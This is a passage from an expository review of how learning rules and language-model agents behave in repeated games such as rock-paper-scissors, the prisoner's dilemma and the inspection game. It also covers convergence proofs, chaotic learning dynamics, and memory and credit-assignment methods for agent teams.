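N_new = φ(1 − κ)N_old + 1

A_new(a) = {φN_old A_old(a) + [δ + (1 − δ)J(a)] r(a)} / N_new

J(a) is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others, and r(a) is what each action earned or would have earned. φ sets how slowly old experience fades, and κ sets whether the attractions behave more like averages (0) or running totals (1). δ is the weight on rewards from actions the agent didn't take. If δ is 0, the agent learns only from the actions it took, as in value learning. If δ is 1 and κ is 0, EWA becomes a form of fictitious play.

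Suppose an agent plays rock in the first round, the opponent plays paper, and the agent loses a point. All values and attractions start at 0, the opponent's probabilities start at 1/3, and η is 0.5. For EWA, N starts at 1, φ is 0.8, δ is 0.5 and κ is 0. The updates are:

- Value learning: V(rock) = 0 + 0.5(−1 − 0) = −0.5, and the other values stay at 0.
- Fictitious play: P(paper) = 1/3 + 0.5(1 − 1/3) = 2/3, and P(rock) and P(scissors) fall to 1/6. Scissors should then earn 3 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/6 ≈ 1.83.
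- EWA: N becomes 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. The attraction of rock is −1/1.8 ≈ −0.56, and that of scissors is 0.5 × 3/1.8 ≈ 0.83.

A common way to turn these scores into probabilities is to make each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

| Rule | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Chance of scissors next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value learning | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Fictitious play | −0.17 | 0.33 | 1.83 | 74% |
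| EWA | −0.56 | 0 | 0.83 | 59% |

The value learner learns only that rock lost, while the other two also learn that scissors would have won. If the agent plays scissors next, fictitious play predicted the move best, but one move is weak evidence. Researchers therefore choose the parameters that make thousands of observed moves most probable, then test the predictions on games they left out of the fitting.

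Some versions of EWA adjust their own parameters. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses one in which φ falls when the opponent does something surprising. If an opponent has played rock nine times and plays it again, φ is 1 and the agent forgets nothing. If the opponent switches to paper, φ falls to 0.19 and the agent immediately forgets most of its old experience.

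### Rock-paper-scissors against fifteen bots

Wang and colleagues instead had a computer search for the learning rule. They began with existing records of 129,087 choices that 411 people had made against simple programs, or bots. They then had four language models play the same 15 bots: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each model played each bot 20 times for 300 rounds, so each model made 90,000 choices.

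Seven of the bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time. For example, one cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and another copies its opponent's last move. The other eight adapt by counting patterns in the opponent's play, predicting the next move and choosing whatever beats it. An opponent could beat any of the bots by working out its method.

Both Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did. Against the fixed bots, these models came close to the best possible win rate much sooner, although people eventually reached a similar level. No model did much better than chance against the most complicated fixed bot, and neither did people. People and GPT OSS 120B also did no better than that against the next two most complicated. The hardest adaptive bots exploited people and GPT OSS 120B, whose win rates fell below what random play would achieve. The three stronger models stayed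 slightly above that level.

GPT OSS 120B was the only player whose win rate against the fixed bots fell as the game went on, even though more evidence should have made these bots easier to predict. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model could not make good use of the long history of earlier rounds. If so, giving it only the most recent rounds should stop the decline.

To find rules that describe this behaviour, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a computer program to improve its score. The search began with a program that gave each move a probability of 1/3. A program scored well if it predicted a player's moves accurately and its code was simple. Each program could have up to ten adjustable parameters. The search used half of the games, and the researchers tested the programs on the other half.

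They compared the results with three baselines. The first was the game's Nash equilibrium, which is to play each move at random with equal probability. The second was an extended EWA that keeps separate attractions for each of the 81 possible histories of the last two rounds. The third was a recurrent neural network, which can learn flexible patterns but is hard to interpret.

All the learning models predicted play much better than the equilibrium did. The evolved programs predicted better than EWA for people and all four language models. They did as well as the neural network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and better for the other three language models. Much of the play was still unexplained. For example, a simple program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's actual moves a typical probability of about 49%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

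For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues then examined the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best. All five programs combine value learning with a model of the opponent, but the sizes of the two parts differ:

| Player | Values the program keeps | What it counts about the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 27, one for each action after each pair of previous moves | How often each move occurs (3 numbers) |
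| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 27, as for people | How often each move follows each previous move (9) |
| GPT 5.1 | 27, as for people | How often each move follows each sequence of two moves (27) |
| GPT OSS 120B | 3, one for each action | How often each move occurs (3) |

The difference matters against a bot that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The bot plays each move a third of the time, so a player can't predict its next move by counting how often it plays each one, but a player who tracks which move follows which soon learns that paper nearly always comes after rock. The programs for all four language models also learn from what the actions not taken would have earned, as EWA does when δ is above 0, whereas the program for people does not.

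Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models probably won more because they kept a more detailed model of the opponent. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The program for people can also learn a cycle with its 27 values, but more slowly because it has more values to learn. People also had to remember the result of each round, while the models could read the complete record every time. This difference may explain some of the models' advantage.

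The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 each predicted the other two models' play well. The program for people predicted the language models' play less well than the models' own programs did, and those programs predicted people's play less well than the program for people did. A researcher who uses a language model as a stand-in for people in such a game could therefore be misled, even when the average results look similar.

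### The same rules tested on people and models

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied mentalization, which means working out what others believe and intend. They tested 2,099 runs of language models and 251 people in two games, starting with a list of existing learning rules instead of searching for new ones.

In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking when it does not. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against an algorithm that learned from their choices. The models' prompts showed only the last ten rounds.

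Sohail and colleagues compared value learning, fictitious play, a fixed random mixture, and a more advanced rule they call influence play. Influence play adds a second correction to fictitious play, which accounts for how the agent's own last move will change what the employer expects. This correction has a weight κ (unrelated to the κ in EWA). If κ is 0, influence play is identical to fictitious play.

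| Player | Best-fitting rule with the ordinary prompt | Best-fitting rule when asked to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| People | Influence play | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Influence play | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | Value learning | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | Value learning | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No learning rule beat the fixed mixture | Influence play |

Asking GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini for a prediction seems to have made them much more sophisticated, as it did for GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes. They also earned much more. GPT-4.1's earnings, for example, rose from 18.5 to 27.8 cents a round, about the same as people earned. Accurate predictions cannot explain all of the improvement, because only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance. DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse.

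Another possible explanation is that predicting first made the models less predictable, which can help even when the predictions are poor. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, which made them easy for the employer to exploit. When asked to predict first, they worked in 40% and 47% of rounds, respectively.

In the second game, players played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three opponents. The simplest opponent followed its own habits, the second tried to predict such a player, and the third reasoned one step further. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell steeply.

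Here, EWA did not fit any group best. People were best described by CHASE, in which a player keeps updating its beliefs about how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking. GPT-5 was best described by ToMk, a similar rule with a simpler method for deciding how deeply to reason. CHASE also fitted DeepSeek best with the ordinary prompt, but fictitious play fitted it best when the prompt asked for predictions.

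In both studies, stronger models keep track of their opponents, but the studies differ on how far the models reason about what their opponents predict. All of Wang and colleagues' programs assume that the opponent is not trying to predict the player, while Sohail and colleagues' best rule for GPT-5 allows several steps of reasoning about each other's predictions. The opponents may partly explain this difference. To outsmart Wang and colleagues' hardest bots, a model would have had to reconstruct detailed counts from as many as 299 rounds. Each opponent's method in Sohail and colleagues' game was probably easier to simulate from a short history.

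### Why a good fit does not reveal the mechanism

Neither study shows that GPT 5.1 keeps a table of 27 counts or that GPT-5 runs ToMk. Wang and colleagues describe their programs as hypotheses, and Sohail and colleagues say they cannot give a mechanistic explanation because the models are closed.

Different rules can predict the same behaviour. CHASE and ToMk update their beliefs differently, but they fitted GPT-5's choices about equally well before any penalty for complexity. ToMk scored better after the penalty because it has fewer parameters. That is a sensible reason to prefer it as a description, but GPT-5 may not work in the simpler way.

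The best-fitting rule can also describe behaviour badly. Value learning fit DeepSeek best with the ordinary prompt, but when Sohail and colleagues simulated the game with this rule choosing every move, it worked in 66% of rounds, while DeepSeek had worked in 1.4%. In the original test, the rule only had to predict the next move from DeepSeek's real history, which is easy when a player almost always shirks. In the simulation, it had to build on its own earlier choices, and its behaviour drifted away from DeepSeek's. Influence play passed the simulation test for people. For GPT-5, it reproduced how often the model worked and how much it earned, but not how often it switched.

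Another reason for caution is that the language model starts from the transcript in each round, whereas Wang and colleagues' programs carry their tables from one round to the next. The model might rebuild the counts every round, or it might recognise the bot's rule and state it in a sentence. If it went from guessing to a correct rule in a single round of each game, but in a different round each time, its win rate averaged over 20 games would still rise smoothly, as if it were learning gradually.

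The evolved programs for the language models also use at least one input that the models may never have received. The programs learn from points, and a win adds three times as many points as a loss subtracts. The prompt that Wang and colleagues printed contains no points and describes results only as "win", "tie" or "loss". The programs may still predict well.

Reordering the past rounds in the transcript would be a better test of the mechanism. It should not affect an agent's next move if the agent only counts moves and gives every round equal weight, but it should matter if the agent gives recent rounds more weight or looks for sequences. Researchers can do this even with closed models. With an open-weight model such as GPT OSS 120B, they could also look inside the model for something that behaves like a count or a value, as Wang and colleagues suggest for future work.

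### How far small games generalise

Language models no longer show some of their earlier failures. Wang and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 played rock-paper-scissors no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. GPT-4's difficulties with coordination and its regret against a hostile opponent do not show that language models in general have these limits.

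Other results may depend on how the experimenters presented the game. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* describes a single-round prisoner's dilemma that GPT-4 read as a situation between friends. Defecting is the best response in such a game, but GPT-4 reasoned that it should cooperate because it would have no chance to repair the friendship. The names of the moves can also matter. Sohail and colleagues replaced "rock", "paper" and "scissors" with the letters J, Q and Z because language models tend to favour some of the usual labels.

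The most basic difference from ordinary work is that these games have a few known moves, and the result of each move a player did not make is easy to calculate. Regret, fictitious play and EWA all depend on this. In the routing game, for example, the harness can work out the result of taking the other road. But when a coding team's program fails, nobody knows what score a different plan would have received unless someone tries it.

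## Whether agents that adjust to each other reach stable play

Two agents that keep adjusting to each other may settle down, or they may go on changing for as long as the game lasts. Researchers call play "stable" in at least four senses:

- Play stops changing, so the agents make the same moves, or choose with the same probabilities, round after round.
- Play is near an equilibrium, so no agent could gain much by changing its own policy alone.
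- Play recovers from a disturbance, such as one mistaken move.
- Repeated runs agree, so the same agents in the same game end up doing the same thing.

Play can be stable in one sense and not in another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat agents are in equilibrium but never recover from a single mistake. Two keep-or-switch agents recover within two rounds but are not in equilibrium, because one that changed to always defecting would earn 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, for an expected total of about 31.1 instead of 30. Two agents that play rock-paper-scissors at random are also in equilibrium, although their moves keep changing.

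### Learning the opponent's whole strategy

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that language-model agents can reach an equilibrium without extra training. The proof concerns an agent that does three things each round:

1. It keeps a list of strategies the opponent might be following, with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after seeing the opponent's move.
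2. It draws one strategy from the list at random, according to those probabilities.
3. It works out the best response to that strategy over the rest of the game, and plays it.

Kang calls this posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR). PS-BR includes the random draw because language models choose their output partly at random and do not reliably pick the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose A's list for B contains "always cooperate", tit-for-tat and "always defect", each with probability 1/3. Both agents cooperate in round 1, which rules out "always defect" and leaves the other two at 1/2 each. If A draws tit-for-tat, it cooperates and learns nothing, because both remaining strategies would reply by cooperating. If A draws "always cooperate", it defects, and B's next move reveals which strategy B is following.

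Acting on one draw lowers A's payoff, but Kang proves that the loss is at most 1 − Σp² when payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1. The sum runs over the probabilities on the list. This limit equals the chance that two independent draws would differ. It is 0.5 for A after round 1, and about 0.02 once one strategy has a probability of 99%.

As each agent gathers evidence, its predictions become accurate along the path the game actually takes, and its plan becomes nearly a best response to those predictions. Play then gets arbitrarily close to an equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays close.

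This can work even when the opponent is also learning, because an opponent that adapts only in context still follows a single policy. Kang's agents try to learn the opponent's whole policy, including how it reacts to evidence.

The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and permanent mutual defection would qualify. Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the next move and respond to it. Under similar conditions, these agents reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

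### What the proof assumes

The argument goes back to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer, who proved in 1993 that Bayesian players who always best-respond will approach an equilibrium. Their main condition, called a "grain of truth", is that no player rules out anything that can actually happen in the game. Kang needs a stronger version for PS-BR, in which the opponent's true strategy is on the agent's finite list.

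This condition is hard to meet when both agents learn. B's true strategy is its entire learning procedure, including B's own list, and that list must contain A's entire procedure. John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 that these requirements can contradict each other if players must predict and respond well after every possible history. In 2022, Thomas Norman avoided much of this problem by requiring players to predict and respond well only along the path they actually take.

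Norman's solution still fails for one class of games, which Kang leaves out. In these games, every player can guarantee itself a higher average payoff by randomizing than by choosing a single move that the opponent can anticipate. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. With 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, a player whose move the opponent anticipates gets −1, but a player that chooses at random can average 2/3. The prisoner's dilemma is not in this class, because defecting guarantees a player 1 even if the opponent anticipates it, and randomizing can't guarantee more.

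The proof also assumes that language models update their beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule. Kang cites several papers in support, but one of them, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. If a Bayesian agent samples its next observation from its own predictions, its forecast should not shift on average, and the paper found violations of this property in three experiments. It studied earlier models and data whose order carries no information, so the result does not settle how current models learn in games, but it does mean that the proof's assumption needs separate evidence.

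### Three decision rules in five games

Kang tested the theory on pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. The copies played the prisoner's dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes and three market-like games: one in which two firms time their promotions, one with a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and one called Lemons, in which a buyer faces a seller of uncertain quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, and from round 200 on, each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another. Kang ran 20 games per condition and scored rounds 190 to 200.

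The agents either chose moves directly with the model's reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move before acting, or used PS-BR. One of two scores counted any pair of moves that would occur in either a single-round equilibrium or a chosen cooperative equilibrium. The other counted only the cooperative path, which the prompt described and told the agents to expect. In a further test, the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy private rewards.

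| Decision rule | Any equilibrium | Cooperative path | Any equilibrium, payoffs unknown | Cooperative path, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% in four games, 0% in Lemons | 0% | 69–100% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0–15% |
| PS-BR | 100% | 99.5–100% | 90.5–100% | 73–79% |

The first score is lenient because it depends only on the agents' moves. Two agents that cooperate unconditionally would get full marks in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each could gain by defecting.

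The cooperative-path results separate the rules much more clearly, but PS-BR used a program to choose its replies. The model named the strategy it thought the opponent was using, and the program simulated candidate replies against that strategy and picked the one that earned the most. The other two rules had the same description of the game but no such program. The experiment therefore shows that a model with this kind of program can follow a cooperative equilibrium described in its prompt when it faces a copy of itself, but not that independently built agents would find one. Kang's scores also don't show how quickly play would recover from a mistake.

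### A cycle of best replies

In rock-paper-scissors, very simple learners never settle. Suppose two agents take turns, and each picks the best reply to the other's latest move.

| Step | Who changes | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Rock | Scissors | A |
| 1 | B | Rock | Paper | B |
| 2 | A | Scissors | Paper | A |
| 3 | B | Scissors | Rock | B |
| 4 | A | Paper | Rock | A |
| 5 | B | Paper | Scissors | B |
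| 6 | A | Rock | Scissors | A |

After six steps the agents are back where they started. Each change turned a loss into a win for the agent that made it, but neither agent came any closer to the equilibrium of random play.

More careful learners can cycle too. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes a similar three-move game, devised by Shapley, in which fictitious play ends up in a six-step cycle instead of reaching the only equilibrium. Researchers have proposed dozens of learning rules since the 1950s, but according to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), these rules fail to reach equilibrium in general. The guarantees mostly cover special classes, such as two-player zero-sum games and potential games. In a potential game, a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. The routing games played by GPT-4o are potential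 games, yet agents that read full transcripts still moved between the roads together.

### Chaos in games with many moves

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) randomly generated two-player games with 50 possible moves for each player. The simulated players learned by a form of experience-weighted attraction. Some pairs settled at a fixed point and others in a repeating cycle. In many games, however, play was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grew until long-range prediction became impossible. A move could be very likely briefly and then almost disappear, with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². The learning rule contained no randomness, so the irregularity came entirely from the way the two players adjusted to each other.

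Play tended to settle when players forgot old results quickly and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss, and tended to be chaotic when players had long memories and unrelated payoffs. Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that uses only past data, because the dynamics of play have too many dimensions to predict. This is compatible with Kang's theorem because the agents in that theorem start with the opponent's true strategy on their list of possibilities.

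Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, calculated how common best-reply cycles are. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, 12.5% of games with two moves per player have a cycle, because two of the 16 possible arrangements of best replies form one. With 30 moves per player, 84% of games have a cycle, and 36% have no pair of moves that are best replies to each other. If the payoffs are strongly opposed (a correlation of −0.7), 97.3% of games with ten moves per player have a cycle.

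They also checked whether these cycles predict when better learners will fail to converge. They scored each game by dividing the number of moves per player that lie on cycles by that number plus the number of fixed points. A game with one two-move cycle and one fixed point scores 2/3, and rock-paper-scissors scores 1. In 1,000 random games with 20 moves, this score explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each of six learning rules, including one that anticipated the opponent's learning, failed to converge. The players that failed did not usually follow the best-reply cycle itself, so a cycle is best read as a sign that play may not converge.

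Pangallo and colleagues found that stable play was harder to reach in more competitive games, while Galla and Farmer found stable play in nearly zero-sum games. Memory probably explains much of the difference. Players in the stable zero-sum games had short memories. Among players with long memories, strategies changed in the most complex ways when payoffs were moderately opposed.

All these games had random payoffs, whereas people design real markets and workflows, which may therefore behave differently. Coordination games, for example, have no best-reply cycles. It is an open question whether auctions or price competition resemble the random games.

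### Oscillation and drift in ten-round games

Language-model agents can switch back and forth between moves even when the game gives them no reason to. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, counted how often agents changed their move from one round to the next. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Harmony, where cooperating is best whatever the other agent does.

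The agents switched moves 63.8% of the time on average. An agent choosing at random with fixed probabilities would switch at most half the time. Qwen 2.5 switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 3.3 91.7%, compared with about 32% for Gemma 2 and 37% for Falcon 3. In 591 of Qwen's 600 Harmony games, both agents alternated in every round. If half the agents start with each move and all of them keep switching, the share that cooperates stays at 50%, so the group average doesn't show the switching.

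Mutual retaliation can't explain most of this, because the two agents usually switched together, from both cooperating to both defecting and back. The models may just have avoided repeating their last answer. Lorè and colleagues did not vary how they presented the history, so they could not tell whether the cause was this habit or bad strategy.

When each agent first sent the other a non-binding one-sentence message, switching fell to 18.9%, and the agents cooperated more and earned more. The meaning of the message was only part of the reason. With the history held fixed, a real message from the partner cut Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text cut it by 7.4. Very short messages seem less useful. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), which tested the same four model families, full messages reduced instability in 11 of 12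 comparisons and one-word messages in only five, though many differences were small.

The choices of larger models from an earlier generation drifted instead. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents decide in each of ten rounds whether to put 10 points into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by up to 2.9 and divided it equally among the three. At 2.9, each agent gains 19 points if all three contribute. But a contributor gets back only 9.67 of its own 10 points, so an agent that keeps its points always ends the round with more than if it had contributed, whatever the others do.

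Between 40% and 60% of agents contributed at first, but contributions fell, and by the end most groups had settled on contributing nothing. As play became steadier and closer to the single-round equilibrium, the results got worse for everyone. Agents whose prompts described them as cooperative took longer to settle.

Huynh and colleagues also tried to identify the strategies that language models use in the prisoner's dilemma. They trained a neural network on simulated players that always cooperated, always defected, or followed tit-for-tat or keep-or-switch. It classified about 94% of these players correctly when 5% of their moves were errors. They then applied the network to language models and kept only classifications with more than 90% confidence. Keep-or-switch was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%). The most common label was "always cooperate" for Claude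 3.5 Sonnet (31.7%) and tit-for-tat for Mistral Large (29.9%). In their conclusion, they describe Llama as frequently defaulting to constant defection, which contradicts their own figures.

These labels are weak evidence about stability. If both agents cooperate for all ten rounds, their moves fit three of the four strategies, and Huynh and colleagues counted every label that fitted. Only a defection would show which strategy an agent is following, and therefore whether cooperation would continue after a mistake.

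Claims that agents fail to reach equilibrium are ambiguous in the same way. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents sharing a network or competing as producers tended to cooperate instead of converging to Nash equilibria. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), two language-model firms settled into a range of prices above the competitive level. Such outcomes are not equilibria of a single round, but they could be equilibria of the repeated game if each agent would punish the other for deviating.

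### Small changes and repeated runs

Runs of the same system can produce different results because the software adds randomness, or because the agents magnify small differences in what they read. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) separated the two causes in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*. In their experiments, committees of five agents spent 20 rounds discussing which of three policies to choose. These agents earn no rewards, so equilibrium does not apply, but the other three senses of stability do.

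The researchers first removed all randomness, so exact reruns gave identical results. They then reworded or reformatted the problem description without changing any facts. In nearly all of the 12 scenarios, the committees' preferences moved further apart as the discussion went on, and the final decision often changed. Rewording often changed fewer decisions when the agents judged independently, without discussion.

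On commercial services, repeated runs of a committee diverged even with identical starting prompts and a temperature of 0, which is meant to minimise randomness. In one scenario, the fitted growth rates imply that the distance between runs grew about 1.5-fold from round 3 to round 20 when all the agents used the same model and had no assigned roles. It grew about fivefold in a committee of different models, but only 2.4-fold when those models also had roles, so more variety did not always mean less stability. Letting agents see 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 reduced the divergence in all four scenarios tested. Runs also diverged at temperature 0 in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), where each run gave the agents different names.

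*Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (Shimao and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) tested recovery more directly. The researchers altered the model's internal state while it was writing one token, then let the discussion continue. The alteration changed the text within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 cases (11.8%) where the model had almost chosen a different token, and in none of the 2,560 cases where the choice was clear. The researchers followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The wording never returned to the original, but 12 of the discussions still reached the original decision. Because the researchers selected these 15 cases, the results do not show how often a small disturbance changes a decision in practice.

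### Short games, replaced models and changing payoffs

Kang's theorem applies most directly to long relationships in which the models, prompts and payoffs stay the same. It gives no limit on how long convergence takes. A single unexpected move can rule out a deterministic strategy, but random strategies take much longer to tell apart. Suppose B cooperates 60% of the time, and A initially considers 60% and 50% equally likely. At the average rate of evidence, A needs about 230 rounds before the odds reach 99 to 1 in favor of 60%. Kang measured play after 190 rounds, whereas the experiments on oscillation and drift lasted ten rounds. If the agents know which round is the last, the backward-induction argument against cooperation also applies.

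Replacing a model breaks the assumption that the opponent follows one policy throughout. Suppose A's list again contains "always cooperate", tit-for-tat and "always defect", and 50 rounds of mutual cooperation have ruled out "always defect". B's operator then installs a model that always defects. B's first defection rules out the other two strategies, and Bayes' rule cannot bring back a strategy whose probability is zero. A could keep a small probability for every strategy, or gradually discount old evidence, but then it would never become fully certain about a partner that had not changed. B's behavior before and after the replacement can also be described as a single policy, "cooperate until round 50, then defect", but A would need to have had that policy on its list. The same problem arises at every update if the opponent's weights are still being trained.

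Kang allows agents to start without knowing their payoffs, but the average payoffs must stay fixed and the true ones must be among the possibilities each agent considers. If payoffs change, an equilibrium can disappear. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, if the reward for defecting alone rises from 5 to 6, alternating between defection and cooperation against tit-for-tat earns about 31.6, compared with 30 from steady cooperation. Two tit-for-tat agents are then no longer in equilibrium.

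Language models may also react to changes that should make no difference. Huynh and colleagues multiplied every payoff in their prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10, which leaves every best response the same. GPT-4o defected more at lower stakes, and Mistral Large defected more at higher ones.

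## Lessons kept in memory, prompts and team structure

The agents in these games lost whatever they had learned once the game was over and the harness cleared the context. An agent can carry a lesson into its next task without training, but something has to write the lesson down and later put it back in the context. For the coding team whose median function crashed on an empty list, one round of this kind of learning might go as follows:

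1. The team attempts the task, and the harness saves the transcript.
2. The grader reports that nine of ten tests passed and that an empty list caused an error.
3. A model reads the transcript and the report and writes a lesson, such as "List every special case in the brief before writing code."
4. The harness stores the lesson in a file.
5. When a new task arrives, the harness retrieves the lessons that look relevant and adds them to the prompt.
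6. The team makes its next attempt with the lesson in its context.

The lesson is only a guess about why the attempt failed, and the harness may later retrieve it for a task it doesn't fit.

One origin of this loop is Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. A Reflexion agent reflects in writing on how an attempt went and keeps the reflection for later attempts. Newer systems manage a larger collection of lessons. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025), one model attempts the task, a second analyses the attempt, and a third is prompted to add only missing lessons to a "playbook" without rewriting the rest. This is meant to prevent what *RIZZ* (2026) describes as context collapse, in which repeated rewriting erodes useful detail. In the version of ACE that *AgentStream* (2026) tested, each lesson also has an ID and a count of how often it helped or misled.

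A playbook that only grows eventually becomes too long, so *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) capped its playbook at 100 entries. *RefCon* (2026) explains that ACE shows the model the whole playbook, whereas ReasoningBank retrieves only lessons similar to the current task. GEPA edits the prompt itself and, according to *KACE* (2026), filters the edits with a validation test.

Newer methods don't always beat Reflexion. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested several methods with three open-weight models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task type, agents without memory succeeded on 40.6% of tasks and Reflexion agents on 52.9%. Agents using ExpeL, a 2024 method that extracts general rules from past runs, succeeded on 45.0%, and agents that only retrieved records of past runs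 succeeded on 53.5%. The best method, at 59.9%, kept those records, wrote guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded it afterward. The comparison did not include ACE.

### Assigning credit in words

A team needs to know whose instructions to change. If all the members read the same reflection on a shared failure, a good agent may change its behaviour because of a teammate's mistake. Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, address this with a system that writes separate feedback for each agent. Each agent's policy is a piece of text, and the weights stay fixed. An update has five steps:

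1. The team plays K games. Each agent sees only its own instructions and observations.
2. A "critic" model reads the full record of each game, including the team's reward, and writes an assessment of each agent's contribution.
3. Another call to a model turns each assessment into a suggested change to that agent's instructions. Yao and colleagues call this a language gradient.
4. A further call merges the suggestions from the K games, keeping consistent ones and resolving conflicts.
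5. A final call rewrites the agent's instructions.

With N agents, steps 2 to 5 take 2NK + 2N calls. Twenty agents that learn from five games therefore need 240 calls per update, in addition to the calls they make while playing.

In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, one player puts out plates while the other waits for the onion it needs to finish the soup. The reward shows only that the order failed. The critic traces the delay to the first player, whose new instructions are to watch what its partner needs and time its deliveries to match. In Pistonball, a row of pistons has to move a ball to the left. The critic identifies a piston that stayed up and blocked the ball, and that piston's new instructions are to move down earlier.

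Yao and colleagues compared LangMARL with seven other methods on question answering, mathematics, coding, five Overcooked kitchens and four sizes of Pistonball team. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the language tasks and GPT-4o mini for the games, with five rounds of updates. LangMARL had the highest mean score in all 12 comparisons. The table shows six of these comparisons, with percentage scores for the first three and rewards for the games. TextGrad rewrites prompts using written feedback.

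| Task | Fixed prompt | Reflexion | TextGrad | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions) | 38.8 | 59.1 | 57.3 | 60.2 |
| MATH | 23.2 | 49.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 59.2 | 70.1 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| Overcooked, forced coordination | 73.3 | 138.5 | 85.3 | 148.9 |
| Pistonball, 10 agents | −0.9 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| Pistonball, 20 agents | −11.5 | −1.2 | 14.3 | 22.9 |

The leads on the language tasks are small, and the results table doesn't show how much scores varied between runs. When Yao and colleagues replaced separate credit with the same team feedback for all agents, learning became less stable and final scores fell, which is better evidence for separate credit. But the critic's account of what caused a failure is only a judgement, because the critic reads the record of a game and doesn't replay the game with a different action.

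In the coding task, two agents began with the same general instructions. After five rounds of updates, one wrote code and the other reviewed it, although nobody had assigned these roles. Yao and colleagues expect the method to work less well on tasks with hundreds of steps, where the critic would have to connect a late failure to an early decision.

### Teams that redesign themselves

LangMARL can't add an agent or change who talks to whom. Other systems search for a whole team design, both the roles and the connections between them. AFlow starts with a single prompt to solve the problem, tries additions, and keeps those that raise the score on practice tasks. AgentDropout instead starts with a densely connected team and removes agents and links that seem unimportant.

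In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, So, Jang and Kim (2026) tested whether such designs work outside the subject that shaped them. They used two open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and six sets of questions. AFlow designed each team using at most 100 practice questions and AgentDropout using 60. The researchers then tested each team on all six subjects without further changes, and repeated the process three times. These are the accuracies (in per cent) for AgentDropout with GPT-oss-20B:

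| Test subject | Designed for this subject | Designed for legal questions | Designed for commonsense questions | Designed for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 63.5 | 63.5 | 0.6 | 60.2 |
| Detective puzzles | 47.9 | 44.2 | 0.5 | 46.7 |
| Questions across several documents | 58.4 | 57.4 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| Science | 38.9 | 41.8 | 0.1 | 41.1 |
| Mathematics | 63.8 | 65.5 | 15.7 | 64.4 |
| Commonsense | 72.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 75.3 |

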